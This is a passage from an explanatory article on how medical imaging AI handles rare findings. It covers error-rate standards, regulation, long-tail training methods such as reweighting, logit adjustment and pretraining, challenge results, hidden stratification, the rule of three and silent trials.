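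negative predictive value = 8,910 / (8,910 + 50) = 99.4%

A program that cleared everybody would score 99%. Being cleared by the test lowers a person's risk only from 1% to about 0.56%.

The same thing happens with real products. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes an emergency department where software had a negative predictive value of 99.7% for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Only 4 of the 346 chest X-rays showed a pneumothorax, and the software missed one of them.

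Negative predictive value can also make software look worse than it is. In the British trial it was 94%, so one in 17 cleared patients counted as a miss. Those misses included labelling errors and trivial findings, and only one in 400 cleared patients had a clinically significant miss. A harm limit should therefore count only severe misses and be paired with a minimum sensitivity. Without that minimum, a program that cleared everybody would meet the limit of one miss per 1,000 for any disease rarer than that.

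It is also hard to say where the acceptable error rate should come from. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports that when a Copenhagen hospital began using software to diagnose knee arthritis, the software misjudged the first patient. The team then asked colleagues at a morning meeting how often mistakes would be acceptable. The 44 people whose answers they analysed, secretaries as well as radiologists, accepted an average error rate of 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI. In earlier tests against experts, the software had been wrong 13% of the time and human readers 10–14%, so a limit of 6.8% would have ruled out both.

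The poll was informal and covered only one department, but patients seem to feel the same way. In *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, an interview study in Sweden, participants accepted missed cancers much more readily from radiologists than from AI. Most expected technology used in healthcare to make no mistakes. No screening test could meet that standard, and applying it only to software would leave patients relying on clinicians, who may miss more cancers.

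### No new kind of severe error

Some of the extra suspicion of software is reasonable. Two of the Swedish participants pointed out that one radiologist who misses a few cancers does limited damage, whereas an AI's errors are systematic and could be catastrophic.

Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of severe finding. Clinicians miss 10% of each kind, more or less at random. A model catches nine kinds every time and never catches the tenth. Both miss 10% of findings overall. A patient with the tenth kind who sees two clinicians has a 1% chance of being missed twice. If that patient goes to two hospitals that use the same model, both will miss the finding. Real clinicians' errors are less independent than this, since a faint shadow is hard for anyone to see, but clinicians differ in training and habits, so they are less likely than copies of one model to miss the same finding.

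The software in the Geneva study of head scans failed in this way. It had trouble with old subdural bleeds, all of which the radiology residents found. Under a ban on new severe errors, the software could not clear scans alone until its maker had fixed the problem or found a way to refer such scans, even if its overall record were better than the residents'.

The objection is that a strict ban could do more harm than it prevents. Almost any new method fails in some new way, and a model that halved the number of missed cancers would break the rule if it introduced one rare and serious blind spot. The rule is also hard to apply. If testers divide diseases finely enough, every system will do worse than clinicians on some of them by chance alone, and nobody can check for errors nobody has thought of. A shared fault is also easier to correct, because one update can fix it at every site, but someone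 has to notice it first. Lenskjold and colleagues point out that authorised systems are usually "locked", so they give the same answer to the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one.

None of the standards is enough alone, so it makes sense to combine them for autonomous use. The software's severity-weighted misses should be no worse than those of the clinicians it replaces, and its severe misses should stay under a fixed limit. It should also match clinicians on each of a short list of conditions that kill quickly and that clinicians rarely miss. The list has to be short because proving a match on each condition takes a large number of rare cases.

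### What the rules require

The laws and standards that apply before release explain in detail how to set a target but give almost no guidance on what it should be. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates the risk of each, compares it with limits the manufacturer has set, and reduces it where necessary. It then weighs the remaining risk against the benefit and continues to collect information after release. The standard ranks safer design first among the ways of reducing risk, followed by protective measures such as abstention, and then information such as warnings. A label stating that software cannot detect glaucoma is therefore the weakest kind of protection.

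In the United States, the type of evidence a manufacturer must provide depends on what the device does. IDx-DR falls under the regulation for retinal diagnostic software in eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices*. The manufacturer must measure the device's own sensitivity, specificity and predictive values under the expected conditions of use, with confidence intervals, and show how much the results vary with the operator and the camera. It must also test whether its training programme helps users, and warn them not to use the device to screen for other diseases.

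The requirements are different for software that helps doctors judge whether a lesion is cancerous. eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* requires the manufacturer to test the device alone and to show that clinicians perform better with it than without it. Because the clinician makes the decision, software with real weaknesses could pass if clinicians compensate for them. The regulation also requires enough test cases from important subgroups, such as patients with other diseases, to estimate performance in each. The retinal regulation has no such requirement, although subgroup testing matters more for software used without a clinician. Neither regulation sets a minimum sensitivity. The FDA decides that for each device, as it did with the endpoints of the IDx-DR trial.

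The agency has shown little interest in loosening these controls. The American College of Radiology reports that, under guidance from January 2026, the FDA still oversees software that analyses medical images to recommend a diagnosis. In April the FDA rejected a petition to exempt four types of radiology software from its usual review before sale, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. One reason it gave was that having one device cleared does not show that a company can develop the next one properly.

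In August 2026 the FDA also published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that links the evidence a device needs to its risk. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) stresses that it is not official guidance. Its framework ranks software by how independently it acts and how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. Prescribing antibiotics without supervision for a confirmed throat infection ranks as lower risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The FDA paper is a useful starting point but leaves many questions open, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) points out. For outputs with no single correct answer, the FDA paper suggests a comparison with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", which is again the clinician standard.

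The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. Article 15 requires such systems to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, but the Act sets no numerical thresholds. The manufacturer must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance through backups. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers should check the amended text for the current date.

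Nash and colleagues explain that UK law requires a human operator to be the final signatory on every reported X-ray, which makes autonomous reporting unlawful there however accurate the software is.

### Failure rates and accuracy

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants work to numerical reliability targets. IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic control systems, sets four safety integrity levels. Equipment that has to act no more than once a year may fail dangerously between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 times it is needed at the lowest level, and between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 times at the highest. For equipment in frequent or continuous use, the standard limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour, from fewer than 1 in 100,000 hours at the lowest level to fewer than 1 in 100 million hours at the highest.

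An accuracy target counts errors as a share of all cases, most of which are easy. A failure-rate target counts only dangerous failures, and if it is set per hour, it becomes harder to meet as the workload grows. Suppose a system sees 1,000 patients a year with a dangerous condition and detects it in 99.9% of them. It misses one patient a year, or one every 8,760 hours. The lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61508 would allow about one miss every 11 years. If ten hospitals of that size adopt the system, its sensitivity stays at 99.9%, but it misses ten patients a year.

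The comparison is only an analogy, since a missed diagnosis usually harms one person and an explosion can kill many. The numbers in IEC 61508 are also meant for random hardware faults, such as a relay wearing out. For software, the standard instead prescribes careful development methods, because a flaw in a program causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. Neural networks have this problem too. A second copy of a network will misread the same scan in the same way, so it can't serve as a backup the way a second relay can.

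## Training a system to do better on rare cases

To meet any of these standards, a system has to find more of the rare cases. Developers can train for this in several ways, but each helps with only some of the five types of rare case.

| Method | What the developer changes | Rare cases it can help with |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling and reweighting | How much each training image counts | Rare diseases with a label |
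| Logit adjustment | The balance between scores for rare and common labels | Rare diseases with a label |
| Synthetic images | The number of training images | Rare diseases with a label, plus odd presentations and strange inputs that someone knows how to simulate |
| Self-supervised pretraining | What the network learns before it gets any labels | Rare diseases with a label, odd presentations, and diseases that get a label later |
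| Image-text models | How the network links images to words | Diseases without a label, if radiology reports describe them |

None of these methods helps when the answer is not in the image.

### Making rare images count for more

Resampling trains the network on images with rare labels more often. In the class-balanced version, the training program first picks a label at random and then an image with that label, so every label comes up equally often. Reweighting instead multiplies the loss on each image by a weight, usually one divided by the label's frequency.

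Both methods would reverse the result of the earlier example, in which slightly worse performance on 99,995 images outweighed much better performance on five rare ones. If the two groups count equally, the improvement on the rare images easily outweighs the decline on the others, so the optimiser makes the change.

However, Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that reweighting influences a deep network early in training but matters less and less once the network can fit all its training images. By then the loss on every image is close to zero, so multiplying it by 20,000 makes little difference. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same pattern on a standard collection of small photographs. Byrd and Lipton could restore some of the effect by penalizing large weights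 inside the network, but they saw no principled way to choose the size of the penalty.

Both methods also depend on the labels. The Geneva software missed most old subdural bleeds, but if "haemorrhage" is the only label, old and fresh bleeds get the same multiplier. Someone would have to label the old bleeds separately first.

### Logit adjustment

Menon and colleagues correct the scores directly. After ordinary training, the system picks the label with the highest adjusted score:

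adjusted score = f_y(x) − τ × ln(π_y)

Here f_y(x) is the logit for label y on image x, π_y is the share of training images with that label, and τ sets the strength of the correction. The logarithm of a small share is a large negative number, so subtracting it raises the scores of rare labels the most.

The shadow described earlier was ten times as likely to be a scar as a tumour, because scars were 1,000 times as common. An accurate network's logit would therefore be higher for "scar" than for "tumour" by ln(10), or about 2.3. Setting τ to 1 raises the tumour's logit by ln(1,000), or about 6.9, relative to the scar's, so the tumour's is then higher by 4.6. With τ = 1/3, the two are equal. If the network's probabilities are accurate, τ = 1 minimises the balanced error. They often are not, so Menon and colleagues treat τ as a setting to tune.

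Developers can also build the correction into the loss:

loss = −ln( e^(f_y(x) + τ ln π_y) / Σ_k e^(f_k(x) + τ ln π_k) )

The sum runs over all labels k. During training, the formula adds more to the scores of common labels, so the network must score a rare label well above them to reduce the loss. When the system is in use, the developer removes these additions, and the rare labels keep their higher scores.

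This version assumes one label per image, but a chest X-ray can show several findings. *BeeTLe* (2023), a paper on predicting where antibodies bind to proteins, adapts the loss to labels that are scored separately. For such labels, making the adjustment after training is the same as lowering the threshold for each rare finding, so the system still ranks the images for that finding in the same order.

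*How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) shows that these corrections can have drawbacks. The test used everyday photographs in 100 categories, the largest with 100 times as many training images as the smallest. All three versions tested used the study's own method of altering training images.

| Correction | Accuracy overall | Common categories | Medium categories | Rare categories |
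|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 45.8% | 64.3% | 49.7% | 18.2% |
| Logit adjustment | 47.2% | 62.4% | 48.8% | 26.1% |
| Both | 45.0% | 48.7% | 51.0% | 31.4% |

Adding resampling to logit adjustment gained about five percentage points on rare categories and lost almost 14 on common ones. Even then, the system got fewer than a third of the rare images right.

### Why reweighting cannot add variety

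Logit adjustment assumes that the training images of a rare disease resemble the cases the system will be used on. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that this assumption often fails when there are few examples.

Suppose a disease has ten equally common appearances and the training set contains five random images of it. On average, these show about four of the ten:

10 × (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 4.1

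No matter how heavily the developer weights the five images, the other six will still be missing. Fifty images would show nearly all ten. Heavy weighting can even do harm, because if all five images came from one scanner, the network might learn to recognise the scanner.

Some developers try to add variety with synthetic images. *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main ways to make them. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones, which pushes the first to improve. These networks are prone to "mode collapse", where they produce only a few kinds of image, which is a serious flaw when the goal is variety. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to real images, and can then turn pure noise into a new image. Diffusion models are slower than adversarial networks but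 cover the range of their training images better.

Either kind of generator could learn normal anatomy from thousands of ordinary scans and add a known tumour to images of many bodies. But it has no examples from which to learn the six missing appearances. A person may be able to supply some of them. For example, a developer who knows that old blood looks dark, or that staples leave bright streaks, can simulate those cases and ask a radiologist to check the results.

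### Learning from single examples

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that high accuracy on rare cases requires some memorisation. Developers usually try to stop a network from memorising its training images, because it may learn their quirks instead of general patterns.

He starts from the fact that each label covers many subpopulations, such as different appearances of one disease. In a training set of n images, some subpopulations appear exactly once. Such an image may come from a subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of all cases, so that learning it will help with future patients, or from a far rarer one that will hardly ever turn up again. One image isn't enough to tell which. An algorithm that ignores all one-off images therefore loses the useful ones too, and in a long-tailed distribution the subpopulations those come from together make up a significant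 share of cases.

Feldman measures how far a system has memorised an example by comparing training with and without it:

memorisation = P(correct label if trained with the example) − P(correct label if trained without it)

If the probabilities are 95% and 20%, the score is 0.75. He suggests counting an example as memorised when its score exceeds a fixed level, such as 0.5.

He also calculates how much not memorising raises the error rate. In his example there are 50,000 subpopulations. The second is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only example from their subpopulation. With ten labels, the best achievable error rate is about 15%, and an algorithm that does not fit these single examples adds about 7 percentage points to its error rate.

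Some experiments support this. Feldman reports that when he and Chiyuan Zhang removed memorised examples from collections of photographs, the system's accuracy fell significantly. They also found many pairs of similar, unusual images, one used for training and one for testing, in which accuracy on the test image depended on the training image. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised examples can also help a network handle new combinations of rare features.

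The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), however, says it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets. It also warns that memorisation can hurt when many labels are wrong. This is a risk in medicine, where developers often use software to extract labels from radiology reports, so the label on a one-off image deserves a careful check.

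Feldman's argument also implies that protecting privacy can reduce accuracy. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one person's data can affect the model, also limits memorisation. In one experiment Feldman cites, it reduced accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. Other work he cites found that the images such models get wrong are mostly unusual.

Memorising one image helps only if the network treats other images of the same kind as similar to it. A network already trained on many scans may be better at this.

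### Pretraining on unlabelled scans

Hospitals have far more scans than labels, but self-supervised pretraining lets a network learn from the scans alone. The DINOv2 method, for example, trains a network to produce matching outputs for differently cropped and altered versions of the same image. The developer can then freeze the network and train a small classifier on top of it with whatever labelled images are available.

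*Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning* (Moutakanni, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 840,000 chest X-rays to build RayDINO, which summarises each X-ray in 1,024 numbers. The paper compared RayDINO with five other pretrained models on 75,492 X-rays, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is closely related to average precision.

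| Findings | Share of training images | RayDINO | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 common | Over 10% | 0.570 | 0.561 |
| 11 uncommon | 1–10% | 0.235 | 0.205 |
| 6 rare | Under 1% | 0.227 | 0.161 |

RayDINO's lead was about 2% on common findings and 41% on rare ones, so pretraining seems to help most where labels are scarce.

The measure falls as a finding becomes rarer, so the drop from 0.570 to 0.227 does not show that RayDINO is less than half as good at recognising rare findings. Precision is the share of flagged images that show the finding. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% has a precision of 80% if one image in five shows the finding, but only 7% if one in 200 does. The low score still matters to the people who have to deal with the false alarms.

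The comparison between models also has weaknesses. The test images came from MIMIC, an American collection that also supplied pretraining images for RayDINO and the five other models, so the test does not show how well any of them would work at a new hospital. RayDINO is also more than three times as large as any of the others, which may explain part of its lead.

Moutakanni and colleagues also tested RayDINO on COVID-19, which was absent from its pretraining data. After training on labelled examples, a classifier built on RayDINO distinguished COVID-19, pneumonia and normal X-rays with an average accuracy of 83.9%, compared with 77.8% for the best competing model. Pretraining can make it easier to add a label for a new disease, but some labelled images are still needed.

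In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies and found that neither freezing a pretrained network nor retraining some or all of it was consistently the best way to adapt it. Only 24.5% of the studies had confirmed testing on independent external data.

### Linking images to text

Image-text models can learn from radiology reports, which mention many findings that nobody has turned into labels. In the contrastive version, one network turns an X-ray into a list of numbers and another does the same for text. Training brings the numbers for an X-ray and its own report closer together and pushes those for mismatched pairs apart. The system can then look for a goitre by measuring how close an X-ray's numbers are to those for a phrase such as "enlarged thyroid", without needing any images labelled "goitre".

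Another version learns to write the report word by word. *Med-AR* (Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), from the medical AI company Qure.ai, trained models this way, then kept only the image network and trained it further on labelled X-rays. On X-rays from MIMIC, the larger model's average area under the precision-recall curve for rare findings was 0.144, compared with 0.103 for a contrastive model. But on the company's internal data, the contrastive model did better on rare findings. The report-writing models also had extra training material, including about 100,000 marked regions, so the gain on MIMIC may not come from learning to write reports.

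### The CXR-LT 2026 challenge

The CXR-LT 2026 chest X-ray challenge tested most of these methods. The table gives the average precision that Dong and colleagues report for the six leading teams.

| Place | All 30 labels | Normal | Common (over 10%) | Medium (1–10%) | Rare (0.1–1%) | Very rare (under 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.585 | 0.873 | 0.734 | 0.484 | 0.468 | 0.826 |
| 2 | 0.483 | 0.870 | 0.736 | 0.489 | 0.455 | 0.328 |
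| 3 | 0.460 | 0.835 | 0.695 | 0.424 | 0.435 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 0.430 | 0.852 | 0.690 | 0.429 | 0.359 | 0.347 |
| 5 | 0.395 | 0.796 | 0.661 | 0.384 | 0.368 | 0.258 |
| 6 | 0.236 | 0.780 | 0.568 | 0.281 | 0.157 | 0.038 |

The score for the very rare group is an average over six findings. Much of the winner's lead there comes from perfect scores on two of them, emphysema and hydropneumothorax (air and fluid around the lung), where the runner-up scored 0.121 and 0.013. Scores like these can depend on a single film. The other five teams all did worse on very rare findings than on rare ones.

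Factors other than rarity also made findings hard. The azygos lobe, a harmless variation in lung anatomy, was in the very rare group, yet the top three teams scored between 0.892 and 0.958 on it. The best score for "mass", which can mean cancer, was 0.129. An azygos lobe usually shows as a distinctive curved line, while masses vary in size, shape and position, so a network can probably learn more about an azygos lobe from a few examples.

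The results do not show which method works best, because the winner combined reweighting, a logit adjustment, resampling, pretraining on other chest X-rays and an average of several versions of its model. The fourth-placed team started from a network pretrained on more than 700,000 chest X-rays, so large-scale pretraining alone did not guarantee a top-three place. Dong and colleagues conclude that existing corrections for imbalance are insufficient.

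A second task covered six findings for which the teams had no training labels. The top three teams all used image-text models. The teams were tested on 305 images from the same Spanish source as the training data and only 79 from the United States. The table combines the two sets, and its figures for random guessing are estimates based on the prevalence of each finding.

| Unseen finding | Images showing it, of 384 | Random guessing | 1st place | 2nd place | 3rd place |
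|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoliosis (curved spine) | 273 | 0.71 | 0.878 | 0.737 | 0.606 |
| Bulla (air pocket in the lung) | 36 | 0.09 | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.253 |
| Goitre | 36 | 0.09 | 0.617 | 0.178 | 0.091 |
| Adenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes) | 25 | 0.07 | 0.305 | 0.419 | 0.291 |
| Osteopenia (low bone density) | 14 | 0.04 | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.079 |
| Infarction (tissue death) | 3 | 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.020 |

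The winner's results for goitre and bulla are impressive, given that it had no labels for either finding. The scoliosis scores look better than they are, and the third-placed system did worse than chance. Every test image showed at least one of the six findings, so the systems were never tested on normal X-rays. At the fixed threshold, the winner's average sensitivity was only about 10%. Without labelled examples, a developer has little basis for choosing a better threshold.

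All three systems scored higher on the American images than on the Spanish ones, but this is weak evidence that they would work at a new hospital. The American set had one image of osteopenia and three of infarction. Radiologists also kept only images in which they could confirm a finding, which may have removed the harder ones.

### Compressing the finished model

Before release, a developer may shrink a model so that it runs faster or on cheaper hardware. One method is pruning, which removes some of the network's weights. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested four pruning methods on two types of network and two datasets, removing up to 95% of the weights. One dataset contained chest X-rays with 20 labels, the most common with 44,625 training images and the rarest with 88. The other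 contained images of eight types of skin lesion.

As the networks were pruned, performance generally fell sooner and further on rarer labels than on common ones with every pruning method tested, though there were exceptions. The researchers suggest that a network learns several overlapping ways to recognise a common disease but depends on fewer weights for a rare one. The finding fits Feldman's prediction that compression hurts rare subgroups most because it limits memorisation.

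SNIP, the mildest method, keeps the weights that most affect the training loss. But the researchers trained the SNIP networks after pruning them, while two of the other methods removed weights from trained networks without retraining them, so SNIP's advantage may come partly from the training after pruning. Developers who compress a model by any method should retest it on each rare finding.

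## Testing performance on rare cases before release

A training method may raise a system's sensitivity to rare findings, but only a test can show by how much. Tests usually report average performance over a large set of images, and common cases dominate that average.

### Hidden stratification

A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look quite different. If nobody has labelled these subgroups separately, a system can fail on one of them while its overall score stays high. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

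The clearest example is pneumothorax. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. In a public collection of chest X-rays, 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set already had a drain. A radiologist reviewing one network's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. Given one X-ray with a pneumothorax and one without, the network scored the first higher 87% of the time. It did so 94% of the time when the pneumothorax had a drain, but only 77% of the time when it didn't, so the network had probably learned in part to recognise the drain. It did worse on untreated patients, whose lives were most at risk.

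In a second experiment, a network found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only 90% of the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the total and about a third of the misses.

A model can also fail on a common subgroup. In a collection of limb X-rays, the network did worst on worn joints, which appeared in 43% of the abnormal images, and best on surgical hardware, which appeared in 11%. Worn joints are hard to see, and the original labels had missed 40% of them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore list poor labels, subtle signs and misleading cues such as the drain, as well as rarity, as causes of failure.

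They tried three ways of finding these subgroups. A clinician can list them in advance and label them in the test set, but will leave out any that nobody thought of. The clinician can also look for patterns in the errors, though a very rare type may produce too few errors to form a pattern. Software can also sort the images into clusters and compare their error rates. Simple clustering worked for the drains, which appeared in 84% of the pneumothoraces in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster. It failed for surgical hardware, where the shares were 26% and 29%. Researchers are still developing better search tools, such as the one in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026).

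### A test procedure

A developer can look for failing subgroups before release in five steps:

1. List the types of rare case the system could meet, and rank them by the harm a miss would do.
2. Collect an enriched test set, which contains far more of these cases than would turn up by chance.
3. Fix the threshold before looking at any test results.
4. Report the misses for each type separately, with the number of cases and a confidence interval.
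5. Run a silent trial on live patients.

As a first step, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, recommend an engineering method in which people who know the clinical task identify possible failures and score each one. Their example scores severity and frequency from 1 to 4 each. Multiplying the scores gives a catastrophic failure that happens twice a year the same rank as a trivial one that happens several times a day. For rare cases, failures should therefore be ranked by severity first.

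In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022), Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues tested a hip fracture detector from a hospital in Adelaide. They enriched the test set with fractures, so that it had 200 hips with a fracture and 200 without. Only 14% of the emergency department's hip images showed a fracture, so 400 images chosen at random would have included about 56.

Enrichment gives a more precise estimate of sensitivity, which depends only on people who have the disease. But it makes alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in practice. The detector had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 99.5%, and 191 of its 192 alarms in the test were correct. For a finding present in one image in 1,000, only about 16% of alarms would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

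The cases a developer leaves out also matter. The Adelaide researchers excluded 27% of the available hip images because they showed metal implants. The system can detect such images and skip them, so the exclusion may be safe, but the results do not apply to patients with implants.

The detector made only 10 errors on the 400 hips, but a radiologist who reviewed those errors found abnormal bones unusually often. Six hips in the test set had Paget's disease, which deforms bones, or a severely misshapen joint, and the detector got three of them wrong. The 95% confidence interval for that error rate runs from about 12% to 88%. The researchers also picked out this group because it contained errors, which tends to exaggerate the rate. Liu and colleagues advise treating such findings as tentative until a larger sample confirms them.

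The same detector shows why the threshold must be fixed before testing. On 81 hip images from Stanford, it still ranked fractures above healthy hips almost perfectly. But at the threshold chosen in Adelaide, 0.62, its sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75%. The researchers could restore it only by lowering the threshold to 0.0001 after seeing the results. If they had reported only the ranking or the results at the best threshold, readers would not have known that the detector missed a quarter of the fractures at its original threshold. A hospital can set a new threshold using its own scans, but it usually won't have enough cases of a rare type to do so.

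### The rule of three

Suppose a system is tested on *n* cases of a rare disease and misses none. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives:

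p ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported a series of operations without complications. The rule works for more than about 30 cases, so the table uses the exact formula for the smallest sample.

| Cases tested without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate | Scans needed if one in 10,000 shows the condition | Years needed at five cases a year |
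|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 50,000 | 1 |
| 30 | 10% | 300,000 | 6 |
| 300 | 1% | 3 million | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 million | 600 |

The imaginary screening service sees about five cases a year of each unusual kind. It would need 60 years to show that its system misses fewer than 1% of any one kind, and the system would be obsolete long before then.

Even 300 cases may not be enough, because a good system can easily fail the test. A system with a true miss rate of one in 200 has only a 22% chance of missing none of the 300. After one miss, the developer needs about 474 cases in total to show a miss rate below 1%, and after two, about 630. A system tested on many kinds of case will also pass on some of them by luck. If it missed 1% of cases of each of 200 kinds, and was tested on 300 cases of each, it would still miss none for about ten kinds.

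The rule also assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble future ones. Ten images of the same patient provide little more evidence than one.

### Finding enough cases

Sixty hospitals that each see five cases a year could together collect 300 in a year. But pooling the results can hide a failure at one hospital. If the system missed all five cases there and none elsewhere, the pooled miss rate would be only 1.7%. The Stanford results show that this is a real concern. According to Works in Progress, performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a new hospital, yet 38% of the models in 2024 with a reported number of test sites had been tested at only one.

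Three such services could also find 300 cases by searching 20 years of archived scans. However, a search of old diagnoses finds only the cases that doctors recognised, and those they missed may be filed as normal. The Adelaide researchers reduced this problem by checking surgical records and later scans. Old scans may also come from outdated equipment, or the developer may already have used them for training. Even large archives can contain too few cases. Dong and colleagues combined two archives for CXR-LT 2026, with over 145,000 images in total, but a condition found in one image in 10,000 would appear only about 15 times in a collection of that size.

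A developer could generate 300 synthetic cases in an afternoon, but a perfect score on them would put an upper limit on the miss rate only for synthetic images, which may be easier than real ones. Synthetic cases are more useful for exposing faults, since a system that fails on simulated staples may well fail on real ones. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends this kind of stress test, with severe metal artefacts and unusual anatomy, before a system influences care.

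The quickest solution is to test all the rare kinds together. The imaginary service sees 1,000 unusual scans a year, so it would have 300 in less than four months. But combining the kinds brings back hidden stratification, because a system that missed every case of one kind and none of the other 199 would miss only 0.5% of unusual scans.

Pooling cases from hospitals and archives could provide enough to test a short list of conditions that kill quickly. For most other kinds of rare cases, the upper bound on the error rate will stay too high to justify letting the system clear them on its own.

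### Who is missed once scores become decisions

*Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, July 2026) examined how thresholds affect the detection of rare findings in two collections of chest X-rays, VinDr-CXR from Vietnam and MIMIC from the United States. On VinDr-CXR, a network with standard training missed an average of 66.5% of cases across five rare findings. Giving more weight in training to rare findings in under-represented groups of patients reduced the average to 47.1%.

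The researchers then kept that network's scores and changed only the thresholds for rare findings. The original thresholds balanced sensitivity against precision, the share of flags that are correct. The new ones maximised sensitivity in the worst-served group of patients while keeping precision above a minimum on the data used to set the thresholds.

| Collection | Threshold rule | Rare findings missed | Rare-finding flags per 100 X-rays |
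|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | Balanced | 47.1% | 4.9 |
| VinDr-CXR | Precision of at least 10% | 31.3% | 18.2 |
| VinDr-CXR | Precision of at least 5% | 26.9% | 38.9 |
| MIMIC | Balanced | 86.6% | 6.4 |
| MIMIC | Precision of at least 10% | 81.1% | 7.1 |
| MIMIC | Precision of at least 5% | 74.1% | 19.3 |

Average precision, the measure used in CXR-LT 2026, depends only on how the system ranks the images. It was therefore the same in all three rows for each collection, and it cannot show how many patients a system will miss in use.

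The lower thresholds produced many false flags. The VinDr-CXR test images contained fewer than four rare findings per 100, so at least 35 of the 39 flags per 100 images at the lowest setting were false. On MIMIC, the system still missed about three-quarters of rare findings.

Results also differed between patient groups. On MIMIC, the new thresholds reduced the miss rate in the worst-served age group from 98.3% to 87.3%, still well above the average. On VinDr-CXR, the final miss rate for the worse-served sex was 15.7%. This was unexpectedly lower than the overall average, probably because only 49% of the test images had usable information about the patient's sex.

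The VinDr-CXR figures are based on 56 rare findings, with 3 to 19 of each type. The final system missed none of the 16 cases of interstitial lung disease, but that result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 17%. Detection of pneumothorax, the emergency on the list, barely improved, and there were seven cases of it. Pham and colleagues present their work as a way to measure the problem and do not recommend the system for clinical use.

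### Silent trials

A silent trial tests the whole chain from scanner to output on a hospital's own patients. Clinicians don't see the output, so the trial cannot affect care. This also makes approval easier. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, NHS hospitals could approve such a test as an evaluation of an existing service.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. On images held back from the original data, it ranked a kidney that needed surgery above one that did not 90% of the time. In a silent trial on 523 kidneys in 2020, that figure fell to 50%, no better than chance. At the threshold set beforehand, the model flagged every kidney (100% sensitivity, 0% specificity).

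The main cause was a difference in file format, since the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. The team had first suspected a difference in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected hardly helped. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the figure to about 85%, and a retrained model reached about 91% in a second silent trial.

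Silent trials are good at catching faults like this, which affect many patients, but they are too small to show how well a system handles rare cases. In the 12-month British trial of 63,083 chest X-rays, a condition present in one X-ray in 10,000 would have appeared about six times. Even if the software had caught all six, its true miss rate could have been as high as 39%.

Someone also has to check the outputs. Of the 75 evaluations covered by *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, far fewer reported checking outputs against what was actually wrong with the patients than reported standard performance measures. The review found no formal guidelines for such trials, but an international project called CANAIRI is working on some, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

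### What FDA clearance establishes

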